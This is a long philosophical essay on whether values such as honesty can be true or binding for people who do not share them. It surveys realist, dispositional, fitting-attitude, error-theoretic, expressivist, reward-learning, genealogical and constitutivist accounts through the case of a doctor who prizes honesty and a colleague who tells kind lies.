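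A realist also needs a reason to believe in the facts he proposes. Railton requires these facts to be independent of our opinions and to affect us, so that we can learn about them. In his story, Lonnie drinks milk and feels worse. Later he sees a familiar sign for 7-Up, buys a few bottles and wakes up feeling better. After several such trips he comes to want clear drinks whenever he is ill abroad, perhaps without knowing why. His interests have shaped his wants by trial and error. Such interests also explain why Tad, another dehydrated traveller who happened to want clear fluids, recovered sooner. Lonnie's belief about milk can't explain the difference, because he would have felt just as ill however sure he was that milk would help.

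Feedback of this kind works best when the results come quickly and the person can feel them. Railton accepts that it is unreliable, and that people may never discover some of their deepest interests. A doctor who lies to his patients may never feel worse for it, either because lying does him no harm or because the harm is hard to notice.

The theory implies that honesty is good in itself for Ana if a fully informed Ana would want her to seek it for its own sake. She would be mistaken if her wants had departed from her interests, as Lonnie's had. Honesty may also be good for her colleague even though he doesn't value it, just as water was good for Lonnie when he didn't want it, but this depends on what the colleague is like. If his fully informed self would be content for him to go on telling kind lies, Ana's value doesn't point to what is good for him in this sense. Railton calls this kind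 of goodness relational. It exists only because people do, although he thinks the facts behind it are as objective as facts about stones.

Ana probably means more than that honesty is good for her. Railton extends his account to what people morally ought to do, starting with an example from house building. If a roof collapses under snow, we may explain that the rafters ought to have been thicker. We are then stating a fact about what a roof of that design needs to bear that load. Railton thinks that moral "oughts" are also facts about how things are, based on what would be rational if everyone's interests counted equally. On this account, honesty could be morally required because of what it does for people. It would then be a derived value, unless honest dealings are themselves intrinsically good for people.

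### If we would not converge

In the 1989 symposium by Smith and colleagues, David Lewis defines values as exactly those things we would be inclined to value under ideal conditions. Valuing something still means desiring to desire it, and conditions are ideal when we have the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. To test whether honesty is a value, Ana would have to imagine as completely as she could what an honest life involves, including the awful conversations and the trust of her patients, and then see whether she wanted to want it. She can be wrong about value because she can be wrong about what she would want after imagining it properly.

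Lewis calls his theory subjective because it reduces facts about value to facts about our psychology. An obvious worry is that cruelty would become good if some disease made everyone disposed to value it. Lewis can avoid this by taking "we" to mean people as they actually are. By our actual dispositions, cruelty would still be bad in the world with the disease. But people in that world could judge by their own dispositions that cruelty is good, and by those dispositions they would be just as right as we are. Lewis admits that his theory comes "too close for comfort" to making value depend on how we happen to be.

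*Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value* (Egan 2012) discusses another difficulty for theories like Lewis's, which is that people might not end up valuing the same things. Suppose that Ana and her colleague both imagine honesty as fully as possible, and that she ends up desiring to desire it while he doesn't. If a value must be something that all of us would value, honesty isn't one, and perhaps nothing is. We could instead say that honesty is a value for people like Ana but not for people like her colleague. But then they don't contradict each other when she calls it good and he denies it, and she can't say that he is missing something. Or we could let the majority decide, but it is hard to see why being outnumbered should make the colleague mistaken about what is good.

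This didn't trouble Lewis. He concluded that nothing strictly deserves the name "value" if values must meet every condition we associate with them, but that something may deserve it well enough for ordinary purposes. That may be enough for someone who wants to know what to care about, but it will disappoint anyone who hoped to show that honesty is a true direction for the colleague, because the answer depends on whether human psychology happens to be uniform.

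Michael Smith, in the same symposium, wants convergence that doesn't depend on luck. He gives the example of the people of Leningrad, who defended their city during the siege because they loved it. They could have explained that they loved Leningrad and not Berlin because they grew up there, and it would be absurd for them to think that Berliners were making a mistake. But people who fight for justice think that it deserves their devotion, and that someone who doesn't care about it has gone wrong. Smith concludes that moral claims are about what any rational creature would have reason to accept.

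Smith therefore defines right action as what we would desire to do if we deliberated according to valid principles of reason. One candidate is that if someone is in pain and you can relieve it, you have some reason to do so. Ana might propose that if a statement would mislead a patient, there is some reason not to make it. If this is a principle of reason, everyone who reasons well will converge on it, and her colleague is mistaken even if he is perfectly happy. Smith compares such principles to the principle that someone who wants an end should want the means to it.

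The comparison shows what a moral principle of reason would be like, but not that any exist. The colleague isn't frustrating himself, as someone who ignores the means to his own ends is, and he may reason flawlessly about everything else. Smith quotes the philosopher Simon Blackburn, who calls a knock-down proof that nasty people are unreasonable "the holy grail of moral philosophy". Smith accepts that he has described only how we think of morality. If there are no moral principles of reason, he says, either our moral claims are all false or we must settle for a more modest idea of rightness, perhaps a relativist one.

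### The demon who wants your admiration

Fitting-attitude analyses define value in terms of attitudes without relying on people's attitudes to converge. They hold that something is valuable if it is fitting to favour it. An admirable person, for example, is one it is fitting to admire. "Honesty is good in itself" is then true if it is fitting to favour honesty for its own sake. Ana would be mistaken if she favoured something that didn't merit it, as we are mistaken when we fear a harmless spider.

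But suppose a demon threatens to torture Ana's patients unless she admires him. She then has an excellent reason to admire him, and perhaps she ought to take a pill that would make her do so, even though he isn't admirable. So something isn't valuable just because there are reasons to favour it, and the buck-passing account needs to rule out reasons of the wrong kind.

One reply is that the threat gives Ana a reason to make herself admire the demon, which is a reason for an action, but no reason to admire him. This fits the fact that she couldn't come to admire him just by thinking about the threat, but could by learning that he had once done something brave. Others reply that the threat does give her a reason to admire him, but that admiring him would be useful without being fitting. Both replies give the right answer about the demon, but they rely on our already knowing what bears on whether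 someone deserves admiration. A person who didn't understand "good" may therefore not learn much from being told that it means "fitting to favour".

Defenders usually assume that if it is fitting for one person to favour something, it is fitting for everyone. That would make honesty correct for the colleague too. But the assumption also implies, oddly, that if two children are equally good, a mother who responds fittingly will care no more for her own child than for a stranger's. We could avoid this by letting her relationship to the child affect what is fitting for her, but then the colleague could ask whether something about him also makes it fitting for him to favour kindness over honesty.

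### Doing without value facts

In *Ethics* (1977), J. L. Mackie claims that there are no objective values for any of these theories to describe. His first argument, from relativity, is based on the variation in moral codes between societies. He thinks it more likely that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously than that they live monogamously because they saw it was right. A realist can reply that societies apply the same general principles in different circumstances. Two hospitals, for example, may both aim to respect patients but disagree about whether telling them an unwelcome diagnosis shows respect. This explains some of the variation, but Mackie answers that many people form their moral views by reacting directly to particular acts, not by applying general principles.

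Mackie also argues that objective values would be "queer", or unlike anything else we know of. Suppose a lie is wrong because it deceives a trusting patient. We can observe the deception, but what is the further fact that the lie is wrong, and how does the deception produce that fact? Mackie thought an objective value would also need "to-be-pursuedness" built into it, so that anyone who knew of it would be moved to pursue it. This is a strong objection to non-naturalists who accept that description. Railton can reply that his value facts are ordinary natural facts, which people can know without being moved to act on them, though Mackie would then say that they aren't what people mean by objective values.

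Some philosophers, including R. M. Hare, think the dispute is empty. Hare argued that people would care about the same things in a world with objective values as in a world without them, so the two worlds do not really differ. Mackie (1990), in a later printing of *Ethics*, answers that in one world something "backs up and validates" some of people's concerns, and in the other nothing does. He compares Hare's argument to denying that a world of material objects differs from one where minds have the same experiences but there are no such objects. The comparison is apt, because two worlds can differ even if nobody in them could tell which one they were in.

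If Mackie is right, no fact makes Ana's claim true, and her value isn't a true direction for anyone. Most philosophers read him as holding that her claim is therefore false. Berker disputes this reading in *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* (2019). Lossau points out in *Mackie and the Meaning of Moral Terms* that Mackie never endorses without qualification the claim that moral statements can't be true. Someone can deny that objective values exist and still think that "honesty is good" is true in some other sense.

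Expressivists, who think Ana's claim expresses an attitude, take this route. Allan Gibbard, in *Thinking How to Live* (2003), treats judgements about what to do as plans, including plans for situations the planner will never face. Ana plans to tell the truth in her own consultations, and also in the hypothetical case where she is her colleague, with his patients and temperament. He plans to tell kind lies. They disagree because nobody could carry out both plans in the same situation.

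Blackburn adds that expressivists can call value claims true. To say "it is true that honesty is good" is only to say again that honesty is good, so anyone who has the attitude can say it. They can even give the realist's answer to Plato's question. Kicking dogs is wrong because it hurts them, and it would still be wrong if we all came to approve of it. For Blackburn, someone who says this is expressing disapproval of dog-kicking, including dog-kicking in a world where everybody likes it. The philosopher Schwarz distinguishes this from pretending. A fictionalist says moral sentences without believing them, whereas Blackburn's expressivist doesn't think they are false.

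So Ana can say that her colleague is missing something, and that he would be missing it even if nobody cared about honesty. He can say the same about her and kindness. Expressivists won't say which attitude matches the facts, because they think there are no such facts. Expressivism therefore allows for a "true direction" in the compass sense if that requires only that Ana can sincerely say these things, but not if it requires something besides her attitude that makes her right and her colleague wrong.

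Smith thinks this leaves too little difference between disapproving and disliking. He dislikes people who grin constantly, but he would happily get rid of the dislike if someone showed him how and gave him a motive. He wouldn't treat his disapproval of injustice this way. An expressivist can answer that Smith has a second attitude: he opposes losing his concern for justice. Smith responds that this second attitude would be as arbitrary as the first, since someone who cared only for himself might be just as opposed to acquiring a concern for justice.

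### Good for whom, or good as what?

All these theories assume that we understand what it means to call honesty simply good. Peter Geach denied this in "Good and Evil" (1956), arguing that "good" works like "big" rather than "red". A red car is red and is a car, and someone who can't tell what it is may still see that it is red. A big flea, however, is big only for a flea. Similarly, a knife that is sharp and easy to hold is good as a knife, but we can't conclude that it is simply good.

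Philippa Foot applied a similar doubt to outcomes in "Utilitarianism and the Virtues" (1985). She asked what it means to call one state of affairs better than another, if it doesn't mean better for someone or better for some purpose. If a rival's illness wins Ana a promotion, the outcome is good for Ana and bad for the rival. Foot thought it might make no sense to ask whether the outcome was also good or bad in itself. Judith Jarvis Thomson went further and held that whatever is good is good in some way, such as good for a person, good at chess or good to eat.

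If they are right, "honesty is good in itself" is unfinished until Ana says in what way honesty is good. She might mean that it is good for patients. But then she would have to give it up when a lie was better for them, and she doesn't want to. She might mean that honesty makes someone a good doctor. This keeps her value fundamental, and it gives the colleague something to be wrong about, since he is a doctor too. He could still agree that he is a bad doctor by that standard and ask why doctors should meet it.

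These arguments show that "good" often depends on a kind or a person. It is less clear that it always does. People say that it is a good thing an earthquake missed a town, and seem to mean that anyone would have reason to be glad of it. A fitting-attitude theorist can explain the claim in exactly this way. Rast considers two states of affairs, one in which John and Mary are good friends and one in which they aren't. If friendship is good in itself, the first is better. More generally, he calls a property *P* "better-making" when the following rule holds for two things *a* and *b*:

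*P*(*a*) and not *P*(*b*) → *a* is better than *b*

Whether John and Mary are friends is a matter of fact, and so is whether a patient heard the truth. Rast infers that a large part of most disputes about value is objective, and he is right about that part. But Ana and her colleague can agree that one consultation was honest and another was comforting, and still disagree about which property makes a consultation better. Rast says we should settle this by comparing the theories behind each view for coherence and explanatory power, as we would anywhere else. That helps if one theory is clearly worse, but Ana's and her colleague's could both be coherent.

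### Ice cream and opera

Realism also has to account for values that differ from person to person without anyone seeming to be wrong. Ana's sister has devoted her life to music and Ana hers to medicine, and it would be strange to call either choice a mistake. In a 2003 paper that Kirwin quotes, the philosopher Don Loeb develops this objection by drawing parallels between moral realism and gastronomic realism, which is realism about what tastes good. He says that gastronomic realism seems "highly implausible, even silly". If the arguments for moral realism support gastronomic realism just as well, perhaps we should trust neither view.

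Many realists reply that taste is a separate matter. Rast thinks that when Alice says chocolate ice cream is better than vanilla and Bob says the opposite, each is only reporting a preference. They aren't disagreeing, so no value is involved. This reply protects realism about honesty if we can say which evaluations are mere taste. But devotion to music is harder to classify than a liking for chocolate, since a musician usually thinks music is worth her devotion.

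Kirwin accepts realism even about ice cream. She compares values to the contents of a professor's study. A janitor notices a banana skin in the wastepaper basket, a botanist notices rare orchids on the windowsill, and a detective notices a faint smell of antiseptic. They notice different things because they have different expertise, but all of those things are really there. Kirwin thinks people differ in their expertise about value too. One person can hear what is good in classical music and another what is good in the blues, often because of what they grew up with.

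On this account, someone who dislikes peanut-butter-cup ice cream is missing something but isn't mistaken, just as a colour-blind person isn't mistaken merely because she can't see red. Someone who prefers it to vanilla doesn't have to think it is better, because the two may be good in different ways. Some kinds of expertise may also exclude others. Kirwin suspects that learning to love opera would weaken her socialist commitments, though she thinks both opera and those commitments have real value.

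Kirwin supports the comparison with colour-blindness by describing how it feels to acquire a taste. When she came to like Rothko's paintings, they seemed to have always had a strange depth that she had just begun to see. A change in taste can also feel like a loss, as when she stopped enjoying art-house films and turned to crime dramas, and she thinks she has lost an ability. But she acknowledges that someone who thinks we create value could describe the same experiences. She aims only to show that realism is compatible with personal differences, and she succeeds. The comparison is weaker as evidence for realism, because we can use instruments to check what colour-blind people miss, but we have no such check for the value of ice cream.

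Kirwin's defence also changes what counts as a true direction. If everyone who lacks a value is missing something, then a liking for peanut-butter-cup ice cream is as much a true direction as honesty is. Ana thinks her colleague is worse off than someone who dislikes ice cream, because he is wrong to lie. Kirwin allows for this, since she thinks words like "wrong" and "ought" apply to some values and not others, and that some comparisons between values have definite answers. But to criticise her colleague, Ana then has to show that these words apply to honesty and that honesty outweighs the kindness he may see more clearly than she does.

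### Which facts?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks philosophers have made all this more mysterious than it is. His essay *Values Are Facts* argues that values are facts like any others, and that we can learn about them from everything else we know. He distinguishes three kinds, depending on whether we look for the utilities and beliefs that would best explain a person's actions, her attitudes to actions (such as approval and surprise), or a community's norms about what people should do. Hanson says he doesn't know what people could mean by "true real values" with no connection to any of these.

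All three are facts, and some are useful. Ana could learn from her own past choices that she cares less about honesty than she thought. But even if she knew every fact of these kinds, including that she tells the truth, that she approves of doing so, and that her hospital expects kind lies, she could still ask whether honesty is good. A reader who commented on the essay made the same objection, that facts about which values people have are not facts about what is valuable.

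Hanson could reply that this is Moore's open question again, and that an open question doesn't prove there are two sets of facts. That is fair, and Lewis also reduces value to psychology. But Lewis says which psychological facts count and why people can be wrong about them. Hanson's three kinds of fact can conflict, as Ana's approval does with her hospital's norms, and he doesn't say which kind determines whether honesty is good. Until he does, "values are facts" is compatible with almost every position in metaethics, including Mackie's, since Mackie never doubted that people value things.

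The table sets out what each position implies about Ana's claim that honesty is good in itself.

| Position | What would make the claim true | What a mistake would be | Is it a true direction for someone who doesn't share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-naturalist realism | The nature of honesty, whatever anyone's attitudes | A false belief about value | Yes, if the claim is true |
| Railton's naturalist realism | Facts about a person that would lead her fully informed self to want her to seek honesty for its own sake | Wants that depart from her interests | Only if honesty is in his interests too |
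| Lewis's ideal-attitude theory | Our being disposed to desire to desire honesty after fully imagining it | Misjudging what we would then value | Only if he would converge with us |
| Smith's ideal-attitude theory, applied to honesty | Principles of reason that would lead any rational person to want to be honest | Ignoring or misapplying those principles | Yes, if there are such principles |
| Fitting-attitude analysis | Its being fitting to favour honesty for its own sake | Favouring what doesn't merit it | Yes, if what is fitting is the same for everyone |
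| Error theory | An objective value, which doesn't exist | Calling anything objectively good | No |
| Expressivism | No separate value fact; to call the claim true is to endorse it | Having an attitude that the speaker rejects | Ana can say so, but in saying so she expresses her own attitude |

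## Asking what the value does and whether that gives it force

We can call a heart that pumps badly a bad heart without a theory of metaethics, because the heart's function gives us a standard for judging it. Some philosophers hope to assess values in the same way, by asking what honesty does, for example. But meeting a functional standard doesn't by itself create a reason to act, since a thumbscrew can do its job perfectly without giving anyone a reason to use it. To give honesty normative force, a functional account has to explain why what honesty does means that a person should be honest. Some accounts start from what a value does in one person's mind, some from what it does for a society, and some from what anyone must accept in order to act at all.

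### Finding out what you value

People often talk as if they discover their own values. A student may say that she thought she wanted to be a surgeon until she tried it, or that she pursued good marks only because everyone around her did. John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on AI alignment, take such remarks literally. If the student learned something about her values, she must have had evidence. But people don't seem able to learn what to care about from facts about the world, so what could the evidence be?

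Rewards are the signals by which a brain registers that something has gone well or badly. A simple learning system just becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to reward. Wentworth and Lorell propose that a human brain also holds beliefs about what its owner values, and treats rewards as evidence for or against those beliefs.

Suppose a diner tries escamoles, a Mexican dish, and enjoys them, so she concludes that they are good. Then she hears that they are ant larvae, feels disgusted and lowers her estimate. Someone tells her they are healthy. She already values health, so she raises her estimate again, although she feels no new pleasure. Finally, she realizes that she has a built-in aversion to putting insects in her mouth and would have felt disgusted whatever she valued, so she discounts the disgust. This last step is ordinary reasoning about causes, just as a wet pavement is weaker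 evidence of rain once we learn that a sprinkler was on overnight.

Ana can reason in the same way. She feels dreadful when a patient weeps at bad news, but most people feel that way when they make someone cry. Her feeling is therefore weak evidence that she cares less about honesty than she thought.

If these are beliefs, they ought to be about something. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) compares a person's values to a fictional character. Harry Potter doesn't exist, but readers can be right or wrong about him, make predictions about him and notice things they had missed. He is "a thing" because we can describe all the books and films much more compactly as depictions of one boy. Similarly, a person has values to the extent that we can describe her reward signals compactly as the product of one consistent set of valuations. Wentworth and Lorell accept that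 human reward signals might not fit such a description.

One reader objected that values change rather than being discovered. A teenager who outgrows his ideals hasn't found out what he valued all along, just as wine maturing in a barrel becomes something it wasn't before. Wentworth and Lorell can allow for this, because they think that values can change and can also be discovered. New parents get different rewards from before, so their values have changed. But someone can also be wrong about values that have stayed the same. A man who thinks he values power may find that he is squeamish about trampling on people to get it, and realise that he would always have been squeamish.

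Misleading rewards are harder to identify. If half of a television screen turns blue during a film, viewers blame the television rather than conclude that the hero has turned blue. Wentworth and Lorell say we should likewise treat a drug rush as interference with the signal. But some users say that they love the drug and that the rush shows what they really value. We can check a faulty picture of an apple against the real apple, but we can check a reward only against other rewards. When a reader pressed this point, Wentworth replied that the evidence may never settle such questions, and that two people with similar rewards may differ because of what their brains assumed beforehand. That is consistent, but it means that they can differ without either having made a mistake.

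Even where the evidence is clear, this account, like Hanson's claim that values are facts, doesn't show that what a person values is good. Ana might correctly work out that she values honesty, but a sadist could follow the same steps and correctly conclude that he values cruelty.

### Meat or dairy?

Reward may not be the only place to look for a person's values. Engineers build "reinforcement learners", systems that learn from reward which actions to take, and many psychologists use them as models of the brain. One standard method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate *Q* of how much reward each action will eventually bring in each situation. After every action, it updates the estimate:

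new *Q* = old *Q* + α × (*R* + γ × best next *Q* − old *Q*)

Here *R* is the reward just received, α is how fast the system learns, and γ is how much weight it gives future rewards. Suppose Ana's estimate for telling a frightened patient the truth is 2. She tells him, gets a reward of 4, and her best next action has an estimate of 5. If α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, her new estimate is 2 + 0.5 × (4 + 4.5 − 2), or 5.25.

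The formula works only once someone has divided the world into situations and actions. If Ana's colleague sorts consultations only by whether the patient leaves upset or calm, he has no separate estimate for patients who leave calm but misled. He could see hundreds of such patients without learning anything about misleading them. Aronowitz (2024) argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that this division, which she calls a "state space", is part of what a person values.

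Aronowitz's main example is Masha, who grew up as a religious Jew and is now an atheist. Masha no longer thinks the dietary laws matter. Yet when she plans lunch, she still asks whether to have meat or dairy, and she may end up with a different meal than if she had asked whether to have something spicy. Aronowitz concludes that Masha still partly values her old way of life.

Aronowitz argues that a person's state space does more than reflect values located elsewhere. An engineer building a robot to escape from mazes would first decide what to reward, and then choose the simplest map that let the robot earn it, so the robot's state space would only reflect the engineer's choice of reward. But people don't build their state spaces from their current goals. Aronowitz cites a study in which French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. French speakers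 tended to mark a new event when a moving figure changed direction, and German speakers didn't, in line with how the two languages use verbs of motion. If language and personal history shape the state space independently of reward, she argues, we can't treat it as a mere reflection of reward.

This shows that the state space affects choices independently, but not that it is a form of valuing. Masha doesn't believe that separating meat from dairy is worthwhile, and she wouldn't feel guilty about mixing them, so by Scheffler's conditions she no longer values keeping them separate. She might be compared to someone who has moved house and still reaches for where the light switch used to be.

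Aronowitz gives a better example in Zaid, who doesn't care about birds but spends a lot of time with a brother who does. Zaid gradually gets used to planning around birds and noticing what is good or bad for them. Aronowitz thinks this gives him some reason to start caring about birds, because it is better for a person's values to be coherent. If Aronowitz is right, Ana's colleague could gain a reason to care about honesty just by working beside Ana until he noticed which patients had been misled.

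But coherence alone doesn't determine which way someone should change. Aronowitz also imagines Hamza, who wants to help birds but buys windows without thinking about the coatings that stop birds flying into them. He could become coherent by thinking about coatings or by caring less about birds. Zaid could go back to ignoring birds. Ana might pick up her colleague's habit of noticing who leaves upset, which would give her a reason to move towards his view. To know who should change, we would need to know which way of dividing up the world picks out what matters.

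### Remedies for selfishness

Societies may supply what a single mind lacks, because a rule can be good for a group even if some members dislike it. Philip Kitcher develops this idea in *The Ethical Project* (2011), starting with small bands of early humans. As a review in the London Review of Books explains, these people had evolved "psychological altruism", or acting in another person's interest because it is in that person's interest. But their altruism was patchy. Someone would share food with a friend and steal from a rival, and the band would have to deal with the quarrel.

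Kitcher thinks people eventually learned to govern themselves by rules and commands. Bands could then agree on codes with rules such as sharing and keeping the peace. These codes prevented more quarrels than patching up each one afterwards, and people could live in larger groups. Adams (2012), in *Genealogies of Ethics*, thinks this idea of ethics as a "social technology" is Kitcher's most useful contribution.

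On this view, the original function of ethics was to remedy failures of altruism. A change in an ethical code is progress if the new code does this better, and an ethical claim is true if it survives as codes progress. So honesty might be correct because any code that remedied these failures well would keep some rule against deception.

The argument depends on finding the right function, because the function is supposed to be the standard of progress. Braddock and Rosenberg (2012) think ethics began much earlier than Kitcher says, as a way to solve equally basic problems that people had to deal with before failures of altruism were the issue. Kitcher distinguishes such disputes about the details from the more radical worry that nobody can reconstruct this history at all. Even disputes about the details matter, because if ethics originally served some other purpose, different changes would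 count as improvements.

Even if Kitcher is right about the history, Ana can still ask why the problem that troubled people 50,000 years ago should determine what she does now. Feathers may have evolved to keep animals warm, but that doesn't make it a mistake for birds to use them to fly.

The philosopher David Copp treats norms as solutions to problems that keep arising for people like us, without relying on history. For example, we need to live in societies, but our interests conflict. Roughly, he thinks a moral norm is justified if it belongs to the code that would best enable a society to meet its needs, which include cooperation and internal peace. If that code would require honesty, Ana's colleague has a moral reason to be honest even if he doesn't care about society's needs.

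On Copp's theory, the colleague can be wrong, but whether he is depends on what meets society's needs, which Ana may not like. If a society would meet its needs better by letting doctors tell the occasional comforting lie, the justified code would permit those lies. Her honesty would then be a derived value, and perhaps a mistaken one. Even if the code did require honesty, the colleague could agree that society needs honest doctors and still ask why he has to be one.

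### The last round

The usual answer is that he benefits from honesty too. To see when that is true, suppose people in a small group pool what they know about where to find water and which plants are poisonous. Each honest person gets 3 from a round of pooling. Someone who lies, perhaps to keep a spring for himself, gets 5 in that round, but the others find out and the pooling ends for good. After each honest round, another follows with probability *d*.

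Someone who is always honest expects to get 3 now, 3 with probability *d*, 3 with probability *d*², and so on. The total is 3/(1 − *d*). Honesty pays at least as well as lying when

3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 5, which means *d* ≥ 0.4

| Chance of another round | Expected total from honesty | Total from lying now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.75 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 15 | 5 |

So selfish people can have good reason to be honest if they are likely to meet again. But they lose that reason if they know this is the last round, because an honest person gets 3 and a liar gets 5. If everyone knows there will be ten rounds, they can expect each other to lie in the tenth, so lying in the ninth loses them nothing in the tenth. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

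The reason also weakens when lies are hard to detect. At *d* = 0.8, someone who lies once and then goes back to being honest gains overall if the chance of being caught is less than 1 in 6. Lies would often be hard to detect in Ana's consultations, because a dying patient may never come back and has no way to check what she tells him about his scan.

Everyone in the group would be safer with someone who tells the truth even in the last round, when she gains nothing by it. Only a person who cares about honesty for its own sake will do that reliably. Honesty therefore serves its function best when people value it for its own sake rather than for that function.

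Bernard Williams builds on this thought in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002). Queloz (2018), in *Williams’s Pragmatic Genealogy and Self-Effacing Functionality*, describes Williams's method as a "pragmatic genealogy", which explains a practice by telling a story about the needs it meets. Williams imagines a small society with a shared language but no writing, as a model for working out what any human group would need. People are in different places at different times, so they must rely on one another for information. They therefore need "Accuracy", care in getting their beliefs right, and "Sincerity", a readiness to pass on what they really believe.

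A person gains a good deal from her own accuracy, but the benefits of her sincerity go mostly to others. A group would therefore be full of free riders if its members were sincere only when it benefited them. Queloz says sincerity has "self-effacing functionality", because it is useful only if people have a motive for it other than its usefulness. He contrasts it with eating sweet fruit, which we do because we like it but could keep doing for our health if we stopped liking it. Sincerity wouldn't survive if its benefits were people's only motive for it.

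This seems to put Ana in an awkward position, because she may not be able to go on valuing honesty for itself once she knows that the group needs her to. Williams himself had criticised utilitarians who think that only happiness matters but advise people to treat honesty as good in itself. Such a person has to believe, when she reflects, that honesty is only a means, and forget this when she acts.

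Williams thinks Ana doesn't have this problem if two conditions hold. First, human beings must need, or very nearly need, to treat honesty as good in itself in order to meet their basic purposes. Second, they must be able to do so coherently. For this they need other values and emotions through which to make sense of honesty as good in itself, and not only the knowledge that treating it that way would be useful. The ancient Greeks, for example, connected truthfulness with honour and shame, and Ana might connect it with respect for her patients' freedom. Williams thinks meeting these conditions is enough to make something an intrinsic good, though other things may be intrinsically good without meeting them.

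Queloz adds that Ana's two beliefs are about different things. The first is about the value of honesty, and the second is about how useful it is that she and others value it. She can accept both without thinking that honesty is merely useful, and her reason for telling the truth is still that it is the truth. Similarly, someone can love a friend and know that having friends is good for her health.

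The philosopher Colin McGinn objected that a function can show only that honesty is useful. Williams answers that honesty is good in itself if we need to value it that way and can make sense of doing so. A realist will reject this step. Suppose a society could cooperate only if its members believed in a vengeful god, and the belief fitted well with everything else they cared about. They would need the belief, but it could still be false. Williams would reply that the case is different because people who think a god revealed their morality to them will lose that belief when they learn where their morality really came from, whereas Ana can learn everything about the function of honesty and still respect it.

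The reply is convincing if Ana's value involves no claim that the explanation could undermine. But if she thinks that honesty would be good whatever human beings needed, Williams hasn't shown that she is right, only that she needn't be embarrassed by the uses of her value.

He also doesn't give her colleague a reason to change. Comforting lies work only because patients generally trust doctors, so if every doctor lied like the colleague, his lies would stop working. Queloz points out that this argument persuades only people who already care about what would happen if everyone acted as they do. A determined deceiver can admit that his lies depend on other people's honesty and be glad that they are honest. Williams accepted this limit. He wanted to strengthen truthfulness in people already disposed to it, not to convert the others.

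### Standards that come with acting

For a reason to bind the colleague too, it might have to come from something he can't help sharing with Ana, such as the fact that they both act. Constitutivists hope to show that anyone who acts is already committed to certain standards, and that morality follows from them.

Christine Korsgaard starts from what distinguishes an action from a mere movement. When a few Spartans march north, their march is Sparta's action only if the rulers order it in accordance with the constitution. Korsgaard thinks that a person, too, has many parts, including impulses, wants and the power to reason. A movement is the person's own action only if these parts work together under a principle that the person as a whole could accept. Acting well therefore consists in being unified, and someone who fails badly enough at this hasn't really acted.

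Korsgaard also argues that agency commits us to respecting other people. Ana acts for reasons that depend on how she sees herself, for instance as a doctor. But she could reflect on that role and reject it. Korsgaard thinks Ana must therefore value the humanity that underlies all her roles, meaning her capacity to choose on the basis of reasons. Korsgaard argues that since Ana's patients have the same capacity, she can't consistently value it only in herself. Deceiving a patient would then be wrong because it bypasses his capacity to choose.

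David Velleman instead thinks that to act is to try to do what makes sense to oneself. Schapiro explains that he compares agents to improvising actors who each play themselves. On this view, Ana doesn't lie to a patient partly because she couldn't make sense of herself doing it. According to Clark, Velleman wants to show how morality can be objective by showing first how practical reason can be objective, and then how it supports morality. It does so partly because people understand themselves and one another more easily if they share a way of life.

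The steps are the same in both theories. Every agent has a certain aim in acting, and we can't avoid being agents. So the standards set by that aim bind all of us, and honesty either is one of those standards or follows from them.

Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, challenges the inference from what agency involves to what binds us. Someone who moves a bishop like a knight isn't playing chess, but this matters only if he has a reason to play chess. Enoch imagines a person who grants that agency may require trying to unify himself, but asks why he should be an agent. He would be happy to be a "shmagent", who is just like an agent but lacks this aim. If he needs a reason to be an agent, that reason can't come from the rules of agency, and constitutivists will have left it unexplained.

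The standard reply is that people can opt out of chess but not out of agency. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, gives two arguments for this. First, every other activity, such as playing chess or practising medicine, is already a way of being an agent, and so is deciding whether to take it up. Second, a chess player can stop playing while she considers whether chess is worthwhile, but we can't step outside agency to ask whether to be agents, because asking for reasons is something that agents do.

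Ferrero accepts that people can stop being agents. They fall asleep, they die, and some may decide to end their own lives. But a person who is weighing whether to end their life is looking for a good reason, and so is still following the standards of agency.

This answers the shmagent if we picture him as standing outside agency and arguing his way in, but it doesn't show that agency deserves its authority. Suppose a prisoner has to play chess every day for the rest of his life. He could still wonder whether it matters if he plays well. The constitutivist will answer that wondering commits the prisoner to the standards of agency, though not to those of chess. But a standard could be arbitrary even if a person can't question it without relying on it. Ferrero himself accepts that agency might fail to justify itself when agents reflect on it.

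Other defenders think that both sides have misunderstood the issue. *The Shmagency Question* (2015), by Matthew Silverstein, holds that philosophers have overestimated the objection because they have mistaken the source of agency's authority, which some constitutivists take to be the fact that we can't escape being agents. Hille Paakkunainen argues in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* that agency could give agents reasons to act even if nobody had any reason to be an agent. This seems right as far as it goes, because an explanation of our reasons doesn't have to include a reason for having them, and we could go on demanding such reasons forever.

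For Ana, though, the more serious problem is whether honesty follows from agency. Her colleague acts for reasons, his desires fit together, and his lies make sense to him because he sees himself as kind. If agency requires only this much, he is already a good agent. Constitutivists can add further requirements, such as respect for everyone's capacity to choose, but then he may be able to avoid being an agent in this richer sense. Critics accuse some constitutivists of using the thinner idea of agency to show that nobody can escape it, then switching to the richer one to derive morality. Ferrero defends only the claim that agency is inescapable and leaves it to others to derive particular standards.

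### Outsiders and outdated functions

Suppose a student club has a humiliating initiation. Members value it because it makes them loyal to one another, and it does. We have explained why they value the initiation, but we haven't justified it. Critics make the same point about functional accounts of morality.

Defenders reply that some explanations do support what they explain. Smyth (2023), in *Purity and Practical Reason*, notes that pragmatic genealogies aim both to explain our practices and to justify them. If honesty meets a need that everyone has, and nothing else would meet it as well, then everyone has some reason to want people to be honest. The same can't be said of the initiation, since students could become loyal in kinder ways. But how much an explanation supports a practice depends on how strong its functional claim is. In *Revealing Social Functions through Pragmatic Genealogies*,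 Queloz distinguishes three uses of an imaginary history: to look for possible functions, to argue that an actual practice has a function, and to explain why the practice persists. A history that is good enough for the first use may be far too weak for the third.

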